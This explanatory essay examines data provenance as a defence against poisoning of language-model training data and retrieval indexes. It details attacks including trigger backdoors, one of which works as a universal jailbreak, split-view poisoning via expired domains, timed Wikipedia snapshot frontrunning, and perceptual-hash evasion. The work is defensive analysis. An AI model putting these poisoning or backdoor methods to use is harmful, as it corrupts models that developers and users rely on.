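# Data provenance as a defence against poisoning in retrieval, fine-tuning and pretraining

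## What data poisoning and data provenance are, and the argument that links them

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering data so that an AI system that trains on it or retrieves it behaves as an attacker wants. Data provenance is where a piece of data came from and how it got to where it is now. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) gave nearly the same definition for databases. Since 2017, researchers, an industry standards body and the security agencies of several governments have proposed using provenance to defend against poisoning. They argue that a developer who can check the source of data can keep an attacker's data out, or find it later and remove it.

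The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks on training, and classifies text planted in documents that a model looks up while running as "indirect prompt injection". Other work, such as *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies the stored memories of AI agents, also uses "poisoning" when a system only retrieves the data. The wider usage suits a discussion of provenance because both cases raise the question of where the data came from.

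A poisoning attack may aim to make a system worse at everything, or to make it give one wrong answer to one kind of question. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. NIST names BadNets (Gu et al., 2017) as the first backdoor attack of this type. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. In a language model the trigger can be a word or phrase, and NIST cites one attack in which it worked as a universal jailbreak, meaning that the model stopped refusing requests of any kind when the trigger was present. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally on every input without the trigger.

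### Three places where poison can enter

Suppose an article on a hospital website correctly gives a drug's usual starting dose as 5 milligrams a day. In a comment on the same page, a stranger writes that the usual starting dose is 50 milligrams a day.

The false sentence can reach a language model through the pretraining corpus, the very large body of mostly web text on which a developer first trains the model to predict the next word. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces this route. A crawler fetches web pages; one public archive, Common Crawl, accounts for 97% of the documents available for the open corpus Dolma 3. An extraction program turns each page into plain text and discards menus and other boilerplate. Filters then drop pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or of low quality. The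 researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. They replaced the real comments with poisoned text in a simulation, to avoid harming anyone, and estimated that an attacker who tried pages at random would get text into the final corpus about 0.13% of the time. That rate is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Advertisements also let strangers put text on somebody else's page, but they failed as a route because their main content does not appear in the text extracted from the crawler's output.

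Once training is over, a poisoned sentence in the corpus remains only as a slight change in the model's weights, and undoing that change may mean training again from the start. There is some evidence of this risk in medicine. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of work by Alber and colleagues, describes a simulated attack on a popular training dataset in which even a small amount of false medical text led to harmful models.

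Fine-tuning data is the smaller, selected set of examples a developer uses to adapt a pretrained model. It may consist of questions with answers for the model to imitate, or of pairs of answers that people have ranked. NIST describes this data as low in quantity and high in quality, and notes that developers may deliberately gather it from many people. The stranger could poison it without a web page, by working as a contractor paid to write medical questions and answers. They could supply one answer giving 50 milligrams as the dose, or a batch in which the wrong dose appears only when the question contains some odd phrase, which would be a backdoor.

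A retrieval index is a searchable store of passages that the operator of a retrieval-augmented system has cut from documents. When a user asks a question, the system finds the passages that match it best and gives them to the model with the question. If the hospital page is in the index and the user asks about the drug, those passages may include the comment. No training takes place, so the comment can do harm as soon as it is in the index and stops doing harm when the operator deletes it. Text that the operator meant as reference material can also carry commands because, as NIST points out, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

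An experiment with an invented disease resembled the dose example. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. By that April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted. An outsider can hardly tell from such answers whether a chatbot learned the text in training or looked it up, but the operator can if somebody kept a record.

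### The parts of a provenance record

A provenance record is a statement, attached or linked to data, of where the data came from, when, and who handled it. Anyone, including an attacker, can write such a statement, so the proposals all depend on some cryptography.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Suppose the hospital publishes the hash of its drug page in the morning and the stranger comments at noon. Anyone who downloads the page in the evening and computes its hash will get a different value, and will know that the page has changed, though not how. If the hospital had computed the hash in the evening instead, the values would match, and the hash would protect the false dose along with the rest of the page.

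A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The hospital can use one to vouch for a page, and a forger cannot imitate it as long as the key stays secret. A manifest is a signed bundle of statements about a file, tied to the file by a hash. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Its specification, *Content Credentials*, builds a manifest from assertions, a claim that brings them together, and the signature on that claim. A manifest made to this specification is called a content credential.

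Lineage is the part of provenance that covers how data is processed. Before the hospital page becomes part of a corpus, software extracts its text, removes duplicates, perhaps rewrites it, and merges it with millions of others. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes a system in which the manifest of each derived object points back to the manifests of the objects it came from. The pointers form a graph without loops, which an auditor can use to trace a finished model back to the original datasets, or a suspect dataset forward to every model built on it.

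### The argument in six premises

People who recommend provenance as a defence against poisoning seldom explain their full reasoning. The argument needs six premises, and the dose example can show how each can fail.

1. Integrity: the data in use is the same as the data on record. This fails if an attacker changes 5 to 50 on a server after the hospital's page went on record, and nobody checks the hash.
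2. Origin: the record names the true source. This fails if the attacker puts up a copy of the site under a similar address and the corpus builder logs it as the hospital.
3. Lineage: the record survives processing. This fails if the extraction program writes out the text of the page and leaves the manifest behind.
4. Coverage: too little unrecorded data remains to carry an attack. This fails if the corpus also takes in pages without any record, and the false dose is on enough of them.
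5. Trust: recorded sources do not supply poison. This fails if an insider, say an employee with the right to sign pages, types the false dose into the article.
6. Use: the system acts on the record, by excluding, down-weighting or removing data. This fails if the developer files the records away and trains on everything regardless.

Suppose an attack needs at least *n* poisoned items to work, *u* poisoned items get in without a record that anyone can check, and *r* get in with one. The attack fails as long as *u* + *r* is less than *n*. The coverage premise keeps *u* small, and the other five keep *r* small. Integrity, origin and lineage ensure that each item's record is true, use ensures that the system admits only items whose record names an acceptable source, and trust ensures that those sources are free of poison. If the system down-weights items from doubtful sources, a poisoned item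 from one of them counts for less than one in the sum.

The size of *n* matters a great deal. In a retrieval index, a single passage may be enough if the system retrieves it for the attacker's chosen question. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, Graf and colleagues use a figure of 250 documents from earlier experiments by Souly and colleagues. When *n* is this small, a high percentage of recorded data can be misleading. If 99.9% of a billion documents have good records, a million documents still lack them. A developer can always reduce *u* to zero by discarding every document without a record, but then loses that data for training.

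The stranger's comment on the hospital page is harder to classify than the insider's edit. If the record covers the page as a whole, it correctly lists the hospital as the source, and the failure is one of trust, because a reliable institution has passed on someone else's poison. If the record covered each comment separately, it would list an anonymous visitor as the source, and a cautious system could leave the comment out. How finely a record divides the data therefore determines which premise the argument depends on. This matters for most web pages, because they contain text by several people.

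Provenance can help even if some of these premises fail. For example, a developer who only checks hashes still stops an attacker who swaps files on a server. But the strong conclusion, that provenance records keep poison below the amount an attack needs, requires all six premises, and its advocates differ in how many they address.

### Who makes the case

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 paper by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM Research, appears to be the first work to use provenance against poisoning. It uses the origin and transformation of training points as evidence about which of them are poisonous. The method builds on a test called RONI, which leaves a sample out of training if including it lowers the model's accuracy. The provenance version applies the same idea to groups of points that share an origin, so the provenance record guides the inspection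 but does not replace it. Baracaldo (2018) recommended this method for datasets with a trusted provenance feature, and activation clustering for backdoors. Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in the way the model's internal responses to the training data fall into groups.

Stokes, England and Kane, all at Microsoft Research, make the bolder claim, which relies on cryptography. They observe that methods for detecting poisoned data are statistical, so they produce false positives and false negatives. A hash check makes practically no such errors. In their system, the creator of a dataset hashes the data and labels and signs a manifest. Anyone training a model on the dataset first verifies the signature and hashes. They complain, with some justification, that people copy training data widely with "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website" to authenticate it (MD5 is an old hash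 function that was broken long ago).

Hashes have less of an advantage over detectors than it seems. Checking a hash shows, almost without error, whether data has changed, while a detector tries to identify whether data is poisoned and makes mistakes. A matching hash shows that data is clean only if the dataset was clean when its creator signed it. This is the trust premise, and the paper has no test for it. The paper also assumes that the operating systems, manifest database, software tools and certificate authorities are all secure. It presents a design and an implementation, but no trial against an attacker. Although the title refers to prevention, Stokes and colleagues say in the conclusion that the system mitigates "one class of data poisoning attacks", the class in which a dataset's publisher can sign a manifest for it.

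C2PA, the industry standard, took up the idea in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which cites the Microsoft paper. The guidance says that the hash stored in a dataset's content credential can be used to verify that no poisoning attack has modified the dataset. It also says that a fine-tuned model's credential should list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients, so the record covers lineage too. The guidance defines poisoning as modifying existing training data or adding malicious data. The hash check covers modification and any additions made after the credential is created, but malicious data already in the file by then receives a valid credential along with the rest.

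Government advice followed in May 2025, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its first recommendation is to use data from authoritative sources as far as possible and to track provenance in a signed, append-only ledger, so that no single party can change the data unnoticed and investigators can trace malicious changes to their source. It then recommends hashing data in storage and in transit, and requiring whoever revises the data to sign each revision. If the database of training data fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the operator should abort the run and audit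 the database.

Those measures relate to all six premises to some degree, and the document acknowledges their limits. It repeats a warning that the metadata in a content credential does not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". It also acknowledges that data crawled from the web has no trusted curator to notice malicious edits and no original curated version to hash. It advises organisations that cannot vet such data not to use it until some trust infrastructure exists. The agencies also recommend anomaly detection and cleaning the data before every training run, so they evidently do not expect provenance to be enough on its own. The document lists practices but does not measure how much poisoning any of them would prevent.

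Later versions of the argument tend to claim more. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes to bind dataset identifiers, preprocessing steps and fine-tuning stages to signed metadata on the finished model, and to enter the hashes of training datasets in a public log before training begins, so that nobody can alter the record later. This is a sensible extension of lineage, but the paper also claims that the guarantees then reach the "semantic origins of model behavior". Hashes and logs cannot support that claim, because they can prove that a developer trained on a certain file but not what the model learned from it.

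*Data Provenance*, an entry in a guide from the US research organisation RAND, recommends using filters and trust scores in retrieval so that a system generates answers only from vetted documents. The signals it lists for scoring a source include citation counts, institutional affiliation and how well the content fits the topic, the last of which involves inspecting the content itself.

### The case for inspecting content and behaviour

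Critics can accept the first four premises and dispute the fifth. The comment about 50 milligrams is on the hospital's real page. If the hospital signs the page that evening, the hash matches, the signature is valid and the lineage leads back to the hospital, but the dose is still wrong. On this view, only a method that examines the content, or the behaviour of the trained model, can catch poison from a legitimate source.

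*Utility Under Attack* also asks how much a provenance defence helps when the label is correct but the content is harmful, in this case for systems that rank an agent's memories by source. It reports other researchers' machine-checked proof that no defence based on content or lineage is sound once an attacker can launder poison, which roughly means passing it through a trusted step so that it gets a better label. The proof leaves room for one kind of provenance, in which the system fixes an item's origin when the item is written and lets it gain authority only after corroboration.

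Inspecting data and models for poison has had mixed results. NIST surveys methods that remove outliers from training data, reconstruct likely triggers, or examine a trained model for signs of a backdoor. Most were built for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. Cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. The survey includes a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. NIST says only that detecting poison in large training corpora "may be very difficult". Existing pretraining filters offer little help, though they were not designed for this. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments.

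NIST suggests combining inspection with provenance: developers first clean a dataset, then protect it with provenance and integrity records. This order is reasonable, since protecting a dataset against changes is most useful after someone has examined it. Records also remain somewhat useful after the trust premise has failed. When a model misbehaves, what NIST calls poison forensics can trace the behaviour to particular training samples, and a provenance record can then identify other data from the same supplier.

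The bixonimania case supports the critics of provenance. An accurate provenance record would have shown that the papers came from a preprint server, whereas a careful reader, human or machine, would have noticed that one of them stated outright that it was made up, and that they thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. A defender of provenance can reply that a system acting on the record would have given unreviewed preprints little weight in a medical answer. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Osmanovic Thunström herself had not expected the chatbots to take preprints so seriously.

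The false dose is a harder case for both sides because it contains no joke and no trigger. "50 milligrams a day" is an ordinary phrase, so a statistical test for outliers is unlikely to flag it. To recognise it as false, an inspector has to compare it with a reference work and know that the reference is authentic and unaltered, which is a question of provenance. The NSA guidance suggests another check for crawled data, which is to accept a claim only when it appears on many different websites. This would stop a lone commenter. But Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who uses software to post the same claim under thousands of articles, and the check would stop that attacker only if the system could tell that the comments had one author.

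## Integrity: checking that data has not changed since it was recorded

Data has integrity if it is bit-for-bit identical to what was recorded. The NSA guidance quotes a US intelligence glossary that defines integrity more broadly, as how far people can trust data given its provenance and lineage. For data in transit, the glossary adds a narrower meaning, that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a computer can check it without knowing what the data is about.

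Data can have integrity in this sense and still be false or come from the wrong source. For example, if the hospital page already contained the stranger's comment when it was first hashed, an unchanged copy passes the check. When the hospital deletes the comment, the page becomes more accurate but fails the check.

### How the check works

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each, and users have to download the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommended the following check for such datasets, and the NSA guidance later recommended it too.

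1. The maintainer downloads a file *x* from an address and computes its hash, *h* = *H*(*x*), where *H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256.
2. The maintainer publishes the address, the caption and *h*.
3. Months or years later, a developer downloads whatever is at that address now, *x*′, and computes *H*(*x*′).
4. If *H*(*x*′) equals *h*, the developer keeps the file. If not, the developer discards it.

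The hash function has to be strong. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that degrades an image classifier by subtly altering its training images, recommends comparing the data's SHA-256 or SHA-512 hashes with those of a clean master copy. It warns against MD5 because an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its hash matches. The practical attacks on MD5 require the attacker to prepare both files in advance, so the main danger is a supplier who provides a harmless file and later swaps it for a poisoned one with the same hash.

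The published hash also has to be stored somewhere the attacker cannot change it. If it is on the same server as the file, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

Finally, the hash has to cover everything that an attacker might alter. The hashes supplied with the image collection LAION-5B covered the text of each image's address and caption, so they could not reveal a changed image. Hashing only the files leaves the labels unprotected. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a classifier to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 traffic recordings, after relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars. It then labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks were under 3% of the data. The 48 recordings were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the attack was less subtle than the smaller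 figure suggests. Hashes of the sound files alone would all have matched, because only the labels had changed. Dahme proposes hashing each recording together with its identifier and label, and aborting the training run if anything differs.

### Hashing in pieces

If an attacker flips one label among 100,000, a single hash of the whole dataset shows that the data has changed but not where. Hashing the data in pieces shows which piece changed.

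VAMP, the system by Stokes and colleagues, offers three ways, called bindings, to tie a manifest to data. A static binding is one hash over the whole file, which suits a small dataset, a program or a finished model. A fixed-length chunk binding cuts a large file at equal intervals and hashes each chunk. A box-based binding allows pieces of different lengths, which is useful because deep learning programs process data in minibatches of, say, 64 examples, and two minibatches of text rarely take up the same number of bytes. With one hash per minibatch, the program can check each minibatch just before using it, on every pass through the data. But developers usually find the best minibatch size by trial and error, so the dataset's creator has to compute a separate set of hashes for every size that someone might choose.

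VAMP stores the hashes of chunks as an ordered list. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list for a billion documents would take up 32 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets a publisher commit to all of them with a single 32-byte hash. For four documents it works like this:

- Hash each document to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. These are the leaves of the tree.
- Join *h*₁ and *h*₂ and hash the result to get *h*₁₂. Do the same with *h*₃ and *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
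- Join *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ and hash the result to get the root, *R*.

If anyone alters document 3, *h*₃ changes, and so do *h*₃₄ and *R*. A publisher who announces *R* has therefore committed to all four documents. The publisher can also prove that document 3 is in the dataset without showing the others, by handing over document 3 with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The recipient computes *h*₃, then *h*₃₄, then *R*, and compares the result with the announced root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, explains that the proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* documents. A dataset of a billion documents therefore needs about 30 hashes per proof.

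If a tree hashes documents and internal nodes in the same way, an attacker could present the joined string of *h*₁ and *h*₂ as a document, since its hash is in the tree. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) describes the standard solution of putting a label such as "leaf:" or "node:" in front of each value before hashing it, so that the hash inputs for a document and an internal node can never be the same.

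A root that fails to match does not show where the data changed. To find the change, the developer has to compare the tree with one built from an authentic copy, which can be recognised because it reproduces the published root. Ali and Cassioli give every cell of a table its own leaf, hashed with its column name and row number, so the comparison can identify the exact cell that changed. Their method found every alteration in small synthetic tables. It took 0.19 seconds for a table of 50 rows and 30 columns, about 30 times as long as hashing row by row. At that rate a billion cells would take about a day and a half, so a large corpus would need a faster program or larger pieces of data in each leaf.

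A developer who only wants correct data can download the authentic copy. Knowing which cells changed is useful when a model has already trained on the altered copy. If only the labels in rows 412 and 890 differ, as in Ali and Cassioli's example, a minor retraining may be enough, whereas thousands of flipped labels would call for a full investigation.

The integrity premise concerns the data used in training, but a check at download leaves a gap before the training run. Someone with access to the developer's storage could alter a file during that time. VAMP's minibatch hashes and Dahme's check before training both narrow this gap for the developer. Other work aims to give outsiders evidence of which data was used. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a public random seed can determine which examples go into each training batch, and the trainer reveals a Merkle proof for each example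 to show that it came from the recorded dataset. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a commitment made during training that lets others check any fragment of the data later. A commitment to data does not prove everything about a training run. For example, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its own records do not show that the trainer carried out the computation correctly.

### Split-view poisoning

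These are standard computer security measures, but until recently hardly anyone applied them to large training datasets. Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this.

Maintainers publish lists of addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, points to several hundred terabytes of images. The list is fixed, but the content at each address can change. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new files at the old addresses. The developer then downloads a different image from the one the maintainer saw, which is why Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning.

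They looked up every domain in ten such datasets in 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or of COYO-700M for $60 a year. Newer datasets were somewhat less exposed, but none was safe. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

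The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can succeed without changing them. To make a model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, the researchers found 1,000 captions that already contained the word "apple" and replaced their images with the picture. They did this in a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing only images from domains that were for sale, and trained a model on it. The attack worked for 60% of the pictures they tried. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as explicit in about 90% of cases. For the attacks that worked, *n* in the earlier sum was at most 1,000, out of some 400 million images.

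The researchers bought several expired domains from each of these datasets, returned an error message to every request, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain with a new owner and changed images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M.

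Reviewers for the 2024 security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had been released without hashes since they first posted the paper. Their reply is convincing about current practice, but the reviewers were right that split-view poisoning has a complete, well-known technical solution, which makes it an unusually favourable case for provenance.

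After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets (Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, and four from LAION) began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they observed. But published hashes protect only users who check them. Two older collections of faces, FaceScrub and PubFig, had included hashes for years. For each collection, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them, and for PubFig the user had to run the check separately.

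### The price of a strict check

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions again and compared it with a copy from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites routinely recompress images, resize them or replace them with sharper versions, and any such change produces a different hash.

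A developer who applied the check strictly would therefore lose 62% of the images that were still available. An attacker with $60 could have controlled about 330 images in this dataset, so the check would discard more than 5,000 images for each one the attacker could have poisoned. That loss is hard to justify for anyone who does not expect an attack. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional, and Carlini and colleagues explain that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

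Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison since, or measured again how much of these datasets an attacker could buy. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives recent figures for how many images are still online, based on a download of DataComp, another large list of images, up to April 2026. The researchers obtained a file for 76.1% of the addresses they tried, and 39.6% gave an image that met their size and quality requirements. These figures do not show how many files were the originals. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding a dataset of disaster photographs from a list of addresses, where some links were dead and others could return an error page instead of the image. Its download program confirms that each file has arrived complete, but this does not establish that the file is the picture people originally labelled.

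A perceptual hash gives similar images the same or nearly the same value, so it still matches after an image has been resized. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They are good at detecting accidental changes, but an attacker can defeat them. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes how to alter an image slightly so that it looks the same to a person but has a perceptual hash the attacker has chosen. The method is especially effective against hashes computed by a neural network. An attacker could use it to give a poisoned picture the hash of the picture it replaces. The hash function can't be kept secret, because everyone who downloads the dataset needs it for the check. An attacker who only wants to add a small trigger to the original image may not need this method, since a hash that ignores compression and minor edits may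 also ignore a small patch.

A cryptographic hash is secure because any change to the data changes the hash. A perceptual hash is convenient because some changes leave it the same, but an attacker who knows which ones can hide the poison among them.

Another solution is to store the images instead of linking to them. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keep their own copies of all its images, which they can do because they understand the images to be in the public domain. Copyright prevents this for most web images. The NSA guidance suggests that maintainers periodically download their own datasets again and either remove or review whatever has changed. Review could keep many of the 1.8 million altered images in the dataset, but someone would have to inspect each new version to decide whether it is harmless.

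### Frontrunning and the timing of snapshots

Some datasets avoid the split view because a publisher releases a complete copy. The most important example is Wikipedia, whose rules forbid crawling the live site, so developers download a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could edit an article just before the snapshot, an attack they call frontrunning. The false text then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later.

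The attack depends on predicting when the snapshot program will reach a particular article. In 2022 English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several copies of the program ran in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order, and the whole run took nearly a day. The start time was public and the pace was steady, so an attacker could estimate the time for article *i* as

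*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev),

which is the start of the current run plus the time it took to reach the same article in the previous one. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour.

An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot, or so long before it that an editor has time to undo it. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers combined these figures and estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get false text into 6.5% of articles. Of 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

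The 6.5% figure is better understood as the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could take over. The estimate ignores limits on editing and blocks on accounts, which the researchers expected to keep an attacker well below that share. An attacker who cares about only a few articles, such as the one on the hospital's drug, still has good odds, especially since they can try again. Graf and colleagues add that this work did not test whether the poison survived the text extraction and quality filters applied between a snapshot and a training corpus.

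Hash checks cannot prevent frontrunning, because the false text is already in the snapshot when the hash is computed. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia could snapshot articles in random order. If the run lasts 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, a malicious edit made at a random moment has only about a one in ten chance of being captured before editors find it. Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The corrections have to come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete text selectively.

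Both measures give people more time to inspect the data before it becomes the official record. They work less well when few people watch an article, when an attacker uses many accounts to keep restoring their edits, or when a false statement looks reasonable to an editor. For example, a wrong dose in an obscure article might survive for months.

Wikimedia has since changed its schedule for other reasons. It ended the mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and introduced a new export system alongside the old one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Attackers now have fewer opportunities, but a monthly snapshot may be as easy to predict as a twice-monthly one. The order in which the new system reads articles matters more than how often snapshots are taken. There appears to be no newer estimate to replace the 6.5%.

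### When the hash matches and the data is poisoned

A hash check compares data with an earlier state, so it cannot detect poison that was already there when the hash was recorded. Hashes are sometimes recorded only after a dataset has been released. LAION-400M came out in 2021, and according to Carlini and colleagues, nobody saved the original image files. Its maintainers added hashes after Carlini and colleagues published their paper, so the hashes presumably describe a later download, and an image replaced before that download would pass the check. The researchers did compare later downloads with numerical summaries of the original images. They found that about 180 million images had changed noticeably, but saw no sign of an attack in the domains they examined.

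If an attacker frontruns a Wikipedia snapshot by adding false text just before it is taken, and Wikimedia then hashes that snapshot, the false text will pass the integrity check. The hash also makes the error harder to correct, because a developer who repairs the article in their copy will have a file that no longer matches.

A compromised maintainer is harder to deal with, because someone who takes over the maintainer's account can replace the images and publish matching hashes, and every check will succeed. A digital signature does not help if the attacker has the key. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the existing logs of website certificates. Like the append-only ledger in the NSA guidance, such a log prevents unnoticed changes to old entries. It also stops the attacker from giving different versions to different people. VAMP uses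 a ledger for a similar purpose. Stokes and colleagues point out that the ledger fixes the order of publication, whereas the date in a signature depends on a clock that the signer may have set wrongly. After a break-in, developers could go back to the last version from before it.

The log does not show whether a new version is legitimate. Honest maintainers also change their lists, for example to remove illegal images, and each change produces a new root. A Merkle tree makes it easy to find what changed, but a person or a program still has to judge the change.

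Ali and Cassioli record their roots on a public blockchain so that no administrator can rewrite them. Their guarantees apply only to changes made after the owner has recorded the root, and only if the owner's key is safe. Anyone can record any root on the blockchain, so an entry proves only that some account registered that root at a certain time. A developer has to check separately whether the account belongs to the hospital.

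## Origin: what a signed content credential proves

Anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash does not identify who recorded it. A digital signature connects a record to a key, and a certificate connects the key to a name. The origin premise holds only if that name belongs to the true source. C2PA's content credentials, designed for photographs and video, are the most detailed system for supplying these names.

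### Inside a manifest

Suppose the hospital also publishes its dosing advice as a picture, a chart that gives 5 milligrams as the starting dose. A designer exports the chart from an image editor that supports content credentials. In the terms of the C2PA specification, the editor is the "claim generator", and it builds the manifest as follows:

1. It writes assertions, which are single statements about the file. They can cover the camera or program that produced it, the edits someone made, or a thumbnail. One assertion contains a hash of the file, which C2PA calls the hard binding.
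2. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key.
4. It adds a certificate for the matching public key and embeds the whole manifest in the picture file.

A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named holder. A higher authority may have certified that one, and the chain ends at an authority the person checking already trusts.

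Let *x* be the bytes of the file, *E* the byte positions that the hash leaves out, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ the assertions, *c* the claim and *s* the signature. A program that checks the manifest, called a validator, tests whether

- *H*(*x* outside *E*) equals the hash in the hard binding,
- *H*(*a*ᵢ) equals the hash that *c* lists for *a*ᵢ, for every *i*,
- *s* is a correct signature on *c* under the public key, and
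- the certificate for that key leads back to an authority on the validator's trust list.

If a stranger changes 5 to 50 in the chart, the file fails the first test. If they also update the hash in the hard binding, the file fails the second, and if they then update the claim to match, they need the private key to sign it. *E* can never be empty for an embedded manifest, because a file cannot contain a hash of itself.

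C2PA calls a manifest well-formed if a program can read it without errors, valid if the hashes and signature are correct and the certificate was in force, and trusted if the certificate also leads back to the trust list. A designer who issues their own certificate can therefore produce a valid manifest but not a trusted one.

A credential can also describe a file's sources. If the designer built the chart around a photograph of the tablets, the chart's manifest can list the photograph as an ingredient, and the photograph's own manifest is included with it.

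The blogger Sean Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the trust list, though each belongs to an authority that can certify many products. These authorities issue certificates to the hardware and software that sign claims, so a trusted manifest on the chart may show only that an approved image editor signed it. Version 2.0 of the specification removed people and organisations from the trust model's definition of an actor. A manifest can still contain an identity assertion that names the hospital, but C2PA does not define how to express the identity, and the assertion's reliability depends on the identity scheme the hospital chose.

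A developer who wants data from particular institutions can get around this. C2PA allows a validator to use its own set of trusted authorities, and mentions this option for programs that check content from a fixed group of sources. The developer could get the hospital's certificate directly from the hospital and accept no other certificate as the hospital's. That would also stop an attacker who runs a copy of the site under a similar address, if a program compares the certificates. A person who compares the names on a screen could miss a lookalike letter from another alphabet, a trick that C2PA lists as a threat.

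### Credentials for datasets and models

C2PA's machine-learning guidance recommends one credential for a dataset that fits in one file. For a dataset of many files, it describes a top-level credential that either lists each file as an ingredient or gives an address and a hash for each. The second option adds the maintainer's signature to the check that Carlini and colleagues recommended for image datasets. C2PA uses a plain list here, not a Merkle tree, although it mentions language-model datasets with trillions of items.

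C2PA's guidance also recommends separate credentials for each part of a divided dataset, because an attacker can poison a model by changing which examples are used for training and which for testing, or the order in which they are fed to the model. Its example has one video each for training, testing and evaluation.

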